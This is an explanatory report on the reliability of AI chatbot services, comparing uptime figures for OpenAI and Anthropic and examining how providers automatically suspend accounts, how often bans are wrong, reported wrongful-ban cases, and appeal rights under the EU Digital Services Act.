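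The difference in failure frequency between ChatGPT and Claude in Chu and colleagues' study is too small, and depends too much on the choice of average, to rank the two. Chu and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT failed less often because its median gap between failures was slightly longer (2.0 days against 1.7). But the mean gap was longer for Claude (4.8 days against 4.0). A service whose failures come in clusters can have a short median gap and still fail less often overall.

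Failures at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays than at weekends, and incidents at all three providers peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Chu and colleagues suggest that this reflects use for work, since Character.AI, which people use mainly for leisure, had a different weekly pattern. Another likely reason is that engineers make most changes during their working day. Either way, people in California are more likely to encounter a failure during office hours than the round-the-clock average suggests, and less likely to late at night.

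A company's services also sometimes failed together. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time. About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three services, while 8% of OpenAI's incidents affected all four of its services. Chu and colleagues found no clear link between failures at different companies.

Incidents are much more frequent in later data. Anthropic published about eight incident reports a month in the earlier period, while Wu's archive lists about 33 incidents a month for the company, with duplicates removed. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) lists between 22 and 43 incidents a month for OpenAI from April to October 2026, compared with an average of about nine in the earlier study. Both companies now have many more products that can fail, and Wu also used sources beyond the status pages,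 so these figures don't mean that each service fails four times as often.

The availability of OpenAI's API and that of Anthropic's have moved in opposite directions. Chu and colleagues calculated an average availability of 99.82% for OpenAI's API and 99.92% for Anthropic's. In late 2026, OpenAI's is clearly higher, although the two comparisons may not use exactly the same methods.

Third, Anthropic's failures may have become narrower. Only three of the nine incidents in its log for the first half of November 2026 are listed as affecting both the Claude app and the API. The sample is small, but it includes several products that did not exist in 2024 and can fail on their own.

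The share of reports that explain a failure has hardly changed. Only 6% of the reports that Chu and colleagues examined came with a post-mortem, and 5% of the reports in Wu's archive give a cause.

### Current availability figures

In early September 2026, Notebookcheck reported roughly eight hours of downtime over 90 days for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude, which it calculated from the percentages on the companies' status pages. Those pages give more detail and a later figure for ChatGPT. The table below uses the figures OpenAI published on 26 November 2026 and Anthropic (2026) published on 26 August. Its last column converts each percentage into time over 90 days.

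| Service | Availability | Equivalent downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, 26 November 2026** | | |
| ChatGPT, all 16 components | 99.26% | 16 hours |
| ChatGPT conversations | 99.95% | 1.1 hours |
| ChatGPT login | 99.93% | 1.5 hours |
| ChatGPT's Agent | 99.55% | 9.7 hours |
| APIs, all 14 components | 99.97% | 0.6 hours |
| Codex | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| **Anthropic, 26 August 2026** | | |
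| Claude.ai | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |
| Claude API | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| Claude Code | 99.38% | 13.4 hours |
| Claude Cowork | 99.47% | 11.4 hours |
| Claude Console | 99.87% | 2.8 hours |
| Claude for Government | 100% | 0 hours |

ChatGPT's overall uptime is lower than that of any of its components, so it can't be an average of them. OpenAI seems to count the whole group as affected whenever any component is. The downtime of the 16 components adds up to about 0.8% of the period, close to the group's 0.74%, as one would expect if they rarely failed at the same time. The API figures also fit this explanation. Most of ChatGPT's 16 hours of downtime therefore come from Agent, a feature that carries out tasks for the user. Someone who only wanted to chat would have had trouble with conversations for about an hour and with logging in for an hour and a half.

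Claude.ai is a single component on Anthropic's status page, and the closest match on OpenAI's is probably conversations, at 99.95%. Claude.ai's 99.36% should therefore be compared with that figure rather than with ChatGPT's 99.26%, which would make Claude look slightly more reliable. The APIs are easier to compare. OpenAI's 0.6 hours is much lower than Anthropic's 11.7, even though the periods differ by three months.

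Uptime figures also change considerably within a year. On 10 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported 98.82% for Claude.ai and 99.17% for its API, or about 25 and 18 hours of downtime. Both figures had improved by late August, and Notebookcheck found them at 99.4% and 99.5% on 4 September. OpenAI reported 99.91% for ChatGPT for December 2025 to March 2026, but the figure fell to 99.64% in early September and 99.26% in November. Part of that fall may come from how OpenAI calculates the figure, because the ChatGPT group had only 12 components in March and each new component can also fail.

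### What status pages hide

OpenAI warns on its status page that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. Suppose a provider runs ten equally popular models and one is down for ten hours in 90 days. Average availability across all ten is 99.95%, but people who depend on the model that failed had 99.54%. A clinic whose vendor uses only that model cannot learn this from the average.

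The provider also decides how serious each incident is, and the grade affects the percentage. Chu and colleagues describe the standard calculation at the time of their study:

counted downtime = major outage time + 0.3 × partial outage time.

The availability formula counts a ten-hour incident as ten hours of downtime if the provider calls it a major outage and as three hours if the provider calls it partial. It excludes incidents that the provider labels "degraded performance". In the 14 months of data on Anthropic's API, all 25 outages were partial, so 1,675 minutes of outages counted as 502. Counting them in full would have lowered the API's availability from 99.92% to about 99.72%. For ChatGPT, which had 28 major outages and 42 partial ones, the same change would have lowered availability from 99.66% to about 99.36%.

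Counting partial outages in full would overstate the downtime, since many users can keep working during one. But a fixed weight of 0.3 is also arbitrary, because it counts a failure the same whether it affects 5% of users or 60%. OpenAI's status page has since moved to software from incident.io and may use different weights.

During an outage on 29 September 2026, Claude worked for some people but not for others. At 15:00 UTC, Anthropic announced that existing conversations were mostly working again, but that many users could not sign in, start new chats or upload files. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) advised people who were signed in not to sign out. Eleven minutes later, the company said that most functions had recovered, but that some messages from the past hour might not have been saved. A single uptime percentage would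 not show that some users could continue old conversations while others could not sign in, or that messages may have been lost.

Status pages can also be late. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which tracks user complaints, records a 24-minute ChatGPT outage on 20 August 2026 that OpenAI acknowledged 39 minutes after the first complaints, so the official page showed no sign of the outage while it lasted. Such a delay can leave users unsure whether to wait or to look for a fault in their own equipment. It need not distort the availability figure, because a provider can correct the start time afterwards, as Anthropic often does.

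Independent trackers also give an imperfect picture of outages. Outage.Report counts 22 ChatGPT incidents in the 12 months to September 2026, lasting about 22 hours in total, which is not much more than the total implied by OpenAI's own page for the 90 days to late November. A tracker that relies on complaints will miss failures in features that few people use. Pingoru has the opposite problem because it counts every open incident, however minor. By its measure, OpenAI had at least one open incident 48% of the time in the first 17 days of November 2026, and 58% of the time in July. These figures correctly measure how often something was wrong somewhere in OpenAI's products, but they are a poor guide to how often a particular person could not use ChatGPT.

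Trackers can also make arithmetic mistakes. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) gives an average of 6.8 incidents a month by dividing 166 incidents by two years, but its records begin in March 2026. From then until the last incident it lists, in early October, the average is about 25 a month.

Users whom a provider has locked out of their accounts are the hardest to find in these figures. On 7 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had wrongly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limits, so Claude refused their requests. Pingoru's copy of the notice has no duration, so the incident adds nothing to a count of downtime. On 2 December some customers who had bought more credits could not use them. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic classed this as degraded performance. Claude was completely unavailable to the affected customers,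 but the incident would count as zero under the formula above.

Those two faults appeared on a public page because Anthropic recognised that its own systems were wrong, but the mistaken suspension of a single account would not normally appear there.

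## How accounts are suspended automatically

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), or about 44 a minute, so software must have made most of the decisions. OpenAI finds violations through automated systems, human review and user reports, according to the usage policies quoted in SlashGear's *Can You Get Banned From Using ChatGPT?* Neither company appears to publish how many of its bans a person checked beforehand.

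### From signal to appeal

The process begins with signals, which are facts about an account that may point to a violation. They can include the text of prompts and answers, uploaded files, the connection's location, the payment card and the number of requests. When people report a suspicious-activity alert, OpenAI asks for details of their device and browser and whether they were using a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. It also warns that sharing an account may trigger these alerts.

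Software then applies a rule or calculates a score. A rule checks a yes-or-no condition, such as whether someone opened the account in a supported country. A score estimates how likely a violation is, and usually comes from a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to tell prohibited material from permitted material. The provider sets thresholds for acting on the score. It might ignore scores below 0.5, send a warning for scores between 0.5 and 0.95, and suspend the account for higher scores.

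Thresholds can also apply to an account's activity over time. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on continuing violations across the customer's whole account. The vendor for the clinic described earlier may send every clinic's requests through one account. If enough users elsewhere broke the rules, the vendor could lose access, and the clinic would stop receiving drafts even though its own doctors had done nothing wrong.

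The action depends on the provider and the offence. OpenAI can issue a warning, which leaves access intact, suspend the account temporarily, or close it permanently. It also restricts accounts that an intruder seems to have entered, and disables those whose owners have not completed a required identity or age check. Neither action implies that the owner misused the service. Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, which locks out employees whose own accounts are in good standing.

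OpenAI's email notices give the reason, the next steps and a link to appeal. Users banned by Anthropic must log in to reach the appeal form. They can export their data from the same screen, though the company may limit the export depending on the violation. The appeal may be the first time a person reviews the case.

Suppose the freelance developer's agents spend a night testing a client's website for security holes, under a contract that permits it. The provider's software flags their requests because they look much like an attacker's, and it doesn't take the contract into account. At 2 a.m. the software emails a warning, which nobody reads. At 4 a.m. the flagged requests pass the account's limit, the software suspends the account, and the remaining jobs stop.

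### The main triggers

Content classifiers can mislabel discussion of a prohibited subject as the prohibited act. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a programmer suspected that the ban was triggered by instructions they had written telling a chat moderation bot what to delete. This is only the programmer's theory, but a classifier given the instructions without their purpose could make that mistake.

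To reduce such errors, a provider can use two classifiers in sequence. The first uses little compute and checks every request, and the second checks flagged requests more carefully. If the first wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those, together they wrongly flag 0.1% of legitimate requests (0.02 × 0.05). Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier against competitors who distil its models (train their own models on the outputs) without permission. The classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the company's defences.

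That rate applies to each request, so false flags accumulate as an account is used. At a rate of 0.1%, someone whose software sends 1,000 legitimate requests would expect one false flag on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000), and suspending accounts only after five flags would reduce the chance of a wrongful suspension to about 0.4%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A developer whose ordinary work resembles distillation may trigger the classifier every day, and waiting for repeated flags would then give little protection.

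Matching images against a list is more reliable. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes computed from images already confirmed to show child abuse. A provider computes the hash of each uploaded image and checks whether it is on the list. Matching can't find new images, so Anthropic uses a classifier for those. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US organisation that collects reports of child sexual exploitation. About 84% came from hash matches and 13% from the classifier.

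Providers need to act quickly on payment fraud because someone with a stolen card can use up expensive computing time before the cardholder notices, and the provider may then have to return the money. Fraud detection software typically looks for signs such as a mismatch between the card's country and the user's. OpenAI lists fraud among its reasons for closing accounts, and it asks people who appeal to identify any charges they don't recognise, which should help its staff tell a fraudster from a victim.

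Anthropic bans accounts created from unsupported locations, even if their users have written nothing harmful. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude bans among Chinese users, notes that Claude has never been open to mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to some companies registered elsewhere, depending on who owns them.

Some violations can be detected only by comparing many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could match. Providers therefore look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card or device.

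A mistaken ban can also spread to linked accounts. TMTPost describes a paying user who opened a second account while appealing against a ban on the first, and lost it within a minute of subscribing. Anthropic later restored the first account and apologised. The two accounts shared a card and a network connection, so the second ban plausibly came from a link between them, although the user never learned the reason.

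### Age estimation and identity checks

Adults can lose features or whole accounts because software misjudges their age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals the company uses to estimate age, such as the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave, and it can change later. If it suggests that someone may be under 18, OpenAI moves them to ChatGPT for Teens. The account stays active, but this version restricts some content, including romantic roleplay, which may be the main reason a lonely adult uses the service. An adult can reverse the change by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a company that verifies ages.

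Mistaking an adult for a minor has more serious consequences on Claude, because only adults may use it. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had announced a system that flags suspected minors and automatically deactivates their accounts. TMTPost describes a user in China who had expected to lose their account because of their location. After more than a year, they lost it because the system judged them to be under 18.

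App stores can supply the wrong age too. New laws in certain US states require the stores to verify users' ages and share the information with app developers. Anthropic uses this information to enforce its minimum age. An adult whom the store has listed as a minor may be unable to sign in to the Claude mobile app. Anthropic can't correct the record, so the user has to ask the company that runs the store.

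Where the law requires an age check, people can lose access by missing the deadline. OpenAI gives customers in Italy 60 days to complete the check, then disables the account until they do. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, a recovery check through the payments company Stripe restores access but doesn't change the account's age status. An adult may therefore need a second check, through Persona, to leave the version for teenagers.

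Identity checks can exclude people who lack an accepted document, so failing one is weak evidence that someone would misuse the service. Anthropic asks for a physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It doesn't accept scans, digital licences or temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement driving licence may have nothing valid to show. People can also fail because of a blurry photo, but they get several attempts and can then contact support. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company makes no exceptions to its own process.

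### Why providers act first

Waiting for a human reviewer lets a real violation continue, while acting at once shuts out anyone the software has wrongly flagged. Let p be the probability that a flag is correct, H the harm a violator would do before a reviewer reached the case, and C the harm to a legitimate user who loses access until an appeal succeeds. Acting first does less harm on average when

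p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If 90% of flags are correct, waiting is better only when C is more than nine times H. C can be that large because H lasts only until the flag is reviewed, perhaps a few hours, while C can last for weeks, or permanently if the user never appeals.

A match with a known child-abuse image justifies immediate suspension because the flag is very likely correct and the harm is severe. US law requires providers to report apparent child-abuse material once they know of it, but does not require them to close the account. These cases are a tiny part of enforcement. Even if each of Anthropic's 15,079 reports had led to a separate ban, those bans would be only 0.13% of its total for that half-year.

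Stolen cards and hijacked accounts justify quick action too, because losses grow quickly and a suspension also protects the account's owner. So does large-scale copying of a model, since the copier keeps any data already collected. 许 reports that Anthropic banned some accounts less than two hours after they began. Suspected cyberattacks are harder cases because an attack can succeed overnight, but legitimate security testing produces similar signals, so p is lower.

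Human judgement is most valuable where the evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI sends a limited number of conversations that suggest serious real-world harm for deeper investigation, and consults mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. It notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The case for closing an account before a person has reviewed it is weak when the evidence is an uncertain age estimate or a mild breach from weeks ago. A few more days of access would usually do little damage, and the provider could restrict some features in the meantime.

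Providers can also point to the number of cases. At five minutes each, reviewing 11.4 million accounts would take 950,000 hours, or about 1,050 people working full time for six months. At $50 an hour, that would cost $47.5 million. Anthropic's revenue in that half-year was about $16.3 billion, based on the quarterly figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so the reviews would have cost roughly 0.3% of it. Recruiting so many reviewers would be difficult, and they would have to read a lot of private conversations. Volume is a good reason to ban obvious fakes automatically, but a poor reason to skip review for long-standing customers.

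### How an accurate detector produces many wrong bans

Take a service with 100 million accounts, of which 1% break the rules. Its detector catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If the provider bans every account that the detector flags, the result is

- correct bans: 1,000,000 × 0.9 = 900,000
- wrong bans: 99,000,000 × 0.001 = 99,000.

About 10% of all bans are wrong, even though the detector clears 99.9% of legitimate users. The error rate is small, but it applies to 99 times as many people. In general,

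share of bans that are wrong = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + d × b],

where b is the share of accounts that break the rules (the base rate), d is the share of violators the detector catches, and f is the share of legitimate users it flags.

The provider can raise the threshold to reduce wrong bans, but it will then miss more violators. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates for the same detector.

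| Threshold | Violators caught | Legitimate users flagged | Correct bans | Wrong bans | Wrong share of bans | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 1% | 970,000 | 990,000 | 50.5% | 30,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 900,000 | 99,000 | 9.9% | 100,000 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 700,000 | 9,900 | 1.4% | 300,000 |

Raising the threshold from low to middle avoids suspending 891,000 legitimate users but misses 70,000 more violators, or about one for every 13 users spared. That is worthwhile for most offences. Raising it again to the high threshold spares another 89,100 users but misses 200,000 more violators, more than two for each user spared. That could be worthwhile for spam, but it would be hard to justify for something as dangerous as help with a biological weapon.

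The share of bans that are wrong also depends on how common violations are. If only 0.1% of accounts broke the rules, the middle threshold would produce 90,000 correct bans and 99,900 wrong ones, so more than half would be wrong. If fake accounts raised the share of violators to 10%, there would be 9 million correct bans and 90,000 wrong ones. The provider could then truthfully report that 99% of its bans were correct, even though almost as many legitimate users would have lost their accounts as in the original example.

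### What Anthropic's ban figures show

Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and successful appeals every six months. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The table compares that period with the three that followed. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
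|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Any error rate calculated from the last row depends on the denominator. Overturned bans were 0.37% of all bans and 10.6% of appeals. Anthropic would have wrongly banned 42,000 accounts if the first figure were the true error rate, and about 1.2 million if the second applied to every ban.

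The 0.37% is probably too low because more than 96% of the banned accounts did not appeal, even if every appeal came from a different account. Some of their owners may have been innocent but moved to another chatbot, missed the notice or thought an appeal was pointless. Reviewers will also have rejected some valid appeals. The 10.6% is probably too high as an estimate for all bans, because someone who has done nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than someone running a thousand fake accounts. The periods for bans and appeals also don't match exactly, since a ban in June may lead to an appeal in July.

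A rough estimate needs two numbers that Anthropic does not publish:

wrong bans = overturned bans ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed).

If 30% of wrongly banned users appeal and 80% of those succeed, the 42,000 overturned bans imply 175,000 wrong ones, or 1.5% of all bans. If only 10% appeal and half of those succeed, there were 840,000 wrong bans, or 7.4%. Both pairs of assumptions are plausible. Anthropic could estimate the error rate by having staff re-examine a random sample of bans. With 1,000 cases and a true error rate of around 10%, the estimate would normally be within two percentage points of the true rate.

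Many of the banned accounts were probably not ordinary customers. Sacra, a company research firm, counts about 40 million smaller Anthropic customers in September 2026. If all the banned accounts had belonged to such customers, Anthropic would have banned the equivalent of more than a quarter of them in six months. Most more likely belonged to free users or to people running many fake accounts, but Anthropic does not publish a breakdown.

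The company has also not explained the jump in early 2026. Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold from the previous half-year, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The reports had broadened their stated grounds for a ban before the jump. Anthropic (2025) listed only the Usage Policy for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) added the terms of service and the policy on supported regions for the second half, when bans only doubled. The identity checks that began in April 2026 may have contributed to the jump, as may growth in the number of users and fake accounts. The copying campaigns explain very little of it, because their 24,000 accounts are only 0.2% of the bans.

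Appeals may have succeeded more often because the software made more mistakes or because reviewers became more willing to reverse a ban. Better detection could also have changed which users appealed. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Revenue from violators, and what other companies publish

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic estimates that customers whose use violated its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate covers services Anthropic provided before it limited or ended those customers' access. EconoTimes found the same range in the amended filing of 2 November, which lists revenue of $33.2 billion for the period, so these customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

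By comparison, Sacra attributes 26% of Anthropic's revenue over 12 months to all 40 million smaller customers combined. The violators' share is so large relative to this that much of it probably came from heavy users, such as distillers, rather than people with ordinary subscriptions. The estimate of the violators' share counts everyone the company identified as a violator, so it does not show how accurate the bans were.

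A provider earns money from violators until it finds them, which weakens its incentive to look. But 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Anthropic expanded its enforcement systems in August and September, so its next half-yearly total may be high as well.

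OpenAI and Google don't appear to publish comparable totals of bans, appeals and reversals for ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI's reports on malicious use count networks of users working together, and BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* cites a total of more than 40 networks. A network can contain any number of accounts, so Anthropic's 24,000 fraudulent accounts might count as only three networks, one for each company behind them. Google has published the number of accounts it disabled over child-abuse material, but that number covers all its services. Anthropic's much larger published totals are therefore not evidence that it bans a larger share of its users than its rivals do.

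## Wrongful suspensions, notice and appeal

Most reports of wrongful bans come from the people who lost access, and outsiders can rarely check whether they had broken a rule. An admission by the provider is much better evidence. OpenAI admitted two errors in June 2026, one that suspended accounts and one that cancelled subscriptions. In the other cases below, the evidence that the provider made a mistake comes mainly from users.

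### Cases from April to November 2026

On Friday 17 April, Anthropic closed more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. In an email quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic wrote that its software had detected many signs of a violation and that its team had reviewed them, but it did not name the rule. Belo's staff lost their past conversations, the connections between Claude and their other software, and their saved instructions for routine tasks. They could appeal only through a Google Form.

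Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). By then a complaint on X by Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, had attracted wide attention. Molina later wrote that the ban was apparently a false positive. It is unclear whether the appeal or the publicity led Anthropic to reverse the ban.

Another company, an agricultural technology firm, was still waiting after a day and a half. An employee writing as alpinisme reported in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that about 70 colleagues had woken up to suspension emails. Each email looked like a personal ban, so the employee first wondered what they might have done wrong. The firm's separate API account kept working, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for it, but the administrators could no longer see usage or billing because the ban covered their email addresses.

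On 5 June OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. It confirmed the error on its status page but did not disclose the cause or how many people were affected. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a timestamped copy of the updates, shows that OpenAI first marked the incident as resolved after two hours and 42 minutes. That evening OpenAI was still repairing subscriptions and credits, and it found more affected users. It restored the accounts, emailed their owners and closed the incident almost 17 hours after it began. The status page lists no affected components, so the suspensions probably did not lower OpenAI's availability figures.

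Some people who lost their accounts at about the same time did not get them back when others did. Kanon0917, a computer science student, was still locked out days later and could not reach experiment notes or paper outlines (*Account Suspension Appeal*). OpenAI's staff moved that case to a private support ticket. rvarella had "years of work" in an account that OpenAI closed on 5 June (*Account Deactivated*). A staff member first suggested a new appeal, then wrote that the outcome was unchanged and that OpenAI would give no further information about its decision. Either user may have broken OpenAI's rules, since the company presumably banned some real violators that day too.

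In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) suspected that appealing quickly had made things worse. Madbaron received an automatic refusal, then saw OpenAI restore the accounts of people who had not appealed. Support staff wrote that they could not reopen a final decision. But an OpenAI employee replied on the forum that the company had banned this account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case by hand. The early appeal may therefore have made no difference. Still, if OpenAI's software refuses appeals during a fault and nobody can reopen them, people who appeal promptly could end up worse off than those who wait.

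On 25 June OpenAI wrongly cancelled some subscriptions. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) records that the company fixed the problem in about ten hours and classed it as degraded performance. The notice concerns lost subscriptions, not closed accounts. Several users reported bans at about the same time and suspected a connection, which OpenAI has not confirmed. One of them, onect, used ChatGPT and Codex for daily study and programming (*Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25*, 2026). OpenAI's staff confirmed only that a specialised team was reviewing onect's appeal, and gave no timeline.

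The most detailed complaint from that week is *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26* (2026). Its writer received a notice that mentioned network abuse, appealed with supporting documents and got a refusal almost immediately. Four days after the ban, OpenAI sent a second refusal on the grounds that the appeal had arrived more than 180 days late. If the dates are right, the second refusal was an error in OpenAI's process, whether or not the original ban was justified.

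Claude users in Russia began reporting bans on 1 October. Those banned included a manager at the technology company Yandex and someone who had paid $200 a month for more than a year, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, so these bans may have followed its published rules. Reports from later that month are harder to explain. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes people living outside Russia who lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports to verify their identity. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, where Anthropic does offer Claude.

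Anthropic's published policy restricts use by country and region and does not mention citizenship. Some users with Chinese passports passed the same check, although China is not a supported country either, so a simple ban by nationality seems unlikely. The check could have led Anthropic to review where someone had opened or used the account. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has verified the ban letter one user published. But the letter's wording closely matches the email sent to Belo six months earlier, so it is probably a genuine form letter. Anthropic has not commented on the complaints. At least one user could still export conversations, but that user's appeal failed.

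From 7 November ChatGPT users reported another series of bans. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026) collected the complaints. One Pro subscriber, a member of OpenAI's access programme for security specialists, suspected that connecting through VPN servers in several countries had triggered the ban. OpenAI told another that their account was linked to a banned one, though the user denied having any other account. Several lost their chat histories and notes, and at least one got no email. A subscriber of about four years reported that OpenAI refused a first appeal within minutes and a detailed second one in about a minute, which is too fast for anyone to have read it properly.

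VPNLab.io is a site about VPNs and has a commercial interest in its readers' worries about access, but it acknowledges that the VPN theory is a guess and that the cases may be unrelated. As of 8 November, OpenAI had not explained the bans or disclosed how many there were. Its only recorded response was to direct people from the public forum to the appeal form.

### What a banned user can do

The large providers all let users contest a ban, but they make few firm promises about the process. The table combines their published procedures with reports from users.

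| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the ban | Usually a broad category | Usually a broad category | For one AI service, an error message citing the terms of service |
| How to appeal | Link in the email, or a web form | Form behind the login, or a review request for an organisation | Up to two appeals for some disabled accounts; an email address for the AI service |
| Human review of appeals | Possible, not guaranteed | Possible, not guaranteed | Unclear |
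| Time limit for a decision | None | None | Unclear for AI products |
| Refund | Separate request | Some users report one without asking | Some users report continued billing |
| Data export | Through a privacy request | Directly, after logging in | Possible for some disabled accounts |

OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) that it "may notify" users of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision on appeal. Users can also appeal a warning, according to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* The best time to correct a misunderstanding is at the warning stage, before the user loses access.

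Anthropic has the clearest rules on data, since most banned users with a personal account can export or delete their data themselves. It also lets a member of a suspended organisation request a review for the whole organisation, which should avoid some of the confusion that alpinisme described. It promises only to reply as soon as possible, and warns that responses currently take longer than usual.

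OpenAI's normal export tool requires a working login. Its staff sent rvarella to the Privacy Portal, where people can request a copy of their personal data. But the writer of the June complaint found no export option there and was referred back to the help centre, which sent a general article about exporting. In *Seeking Advice After ChatGPT Account Deactivation and Pending Privacy Request*, someone who had used ChatGPT to reflect during periods of poor mental health was still waiting for an answer to their privacy request. It is much safer to export a copy before anything goes wrong with the account.

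A Google ban can affect a user's email, photos and documents as well as the chatbot, because the same account may hold them all. Google can also disable a single service. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, subscribers to its AI Ultra plan reported losing an AI coding service. One wrote that support staff had passed them between departments for eight days while Google kept charging $250 a month. *Public Data. Public Sources*, compiled by No AI Lockout, a campaign against such bans, lists Google's limit of two appeals for some disabled accounts. That limit comes from Google's general account rules, and the company may handle AI subscriptions differently.

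Refunds vary even within one company. In *None-US Claude users*, Amir6 received separate refunds for credits and membership when Anthropic suspended the account in June over a suspected breach of its country rules. *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* describes a refund notice but no reply to an appeal. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, Sungat had to pursue unused OpenAI API credits through a billing specialist, separately from the appeal.

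### Legal rights in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, covers account suspensions as well as deleted posts. A hosting service, which stores material for its users, must give a statement of reasons when it suspends someone over illegal or prohibited material. The service must state the facts behind the decision, the rule or law the user allegedly broke, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it.

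An online platform, which also makes its users' material public, has further duties. It must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and it may not decide them by software alone. A user who still disagrees can go to a certified outside body, but that body's decision does not bind the platform.

Appeals often succeed on the services that the DSA mainly covers. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Anthropic had a lower rate, overturning about 11 bans per 100 appeals in the first half of 2026. The gap is weak evidence about either system's accuracy, because the EU total covers all kinds of moderation decisions, including deleted posts, and a platform risks little by restoring a harmless post.

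The platform rules probably do not cover most chatbot use, because the conversations are private. They fit features such as a catalogue of shared chatbots or a public forum much better. A chatbot that stores conversations may still count as a hosting service, in which case its provider would owe users a statement of reasons, though it is unclear how far that duty extends. Even then, a ban over a payment card or a passport may not require a statement, because the provider is not objecting to material that the user supplied.

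The two companies report different parts of their services. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users build and share), the developer forum and the video generator Sora. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the DSA's complaint system. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions in this report, so its suspension figures overstate how many people lost access.

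Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that the company considers subject to the DSA, from May to December 2025. Anthropic publishes the counts of enforcement actions and complaints in a separate spreadsheet. Because their scope is narrower, those counts can't be compared with the 1.45 million accounts Anthropic banned worldwide in the second half of 2025, and they don't give an error rate for Claude bans in Europe.

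Outside dispute settlement seems to be of little practical use to chatbot users so far. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, accepts disputes about accounts suspended in the previous six months, which is the kind of help many of the users above wanted. However, its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists only Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube as covered services, not ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

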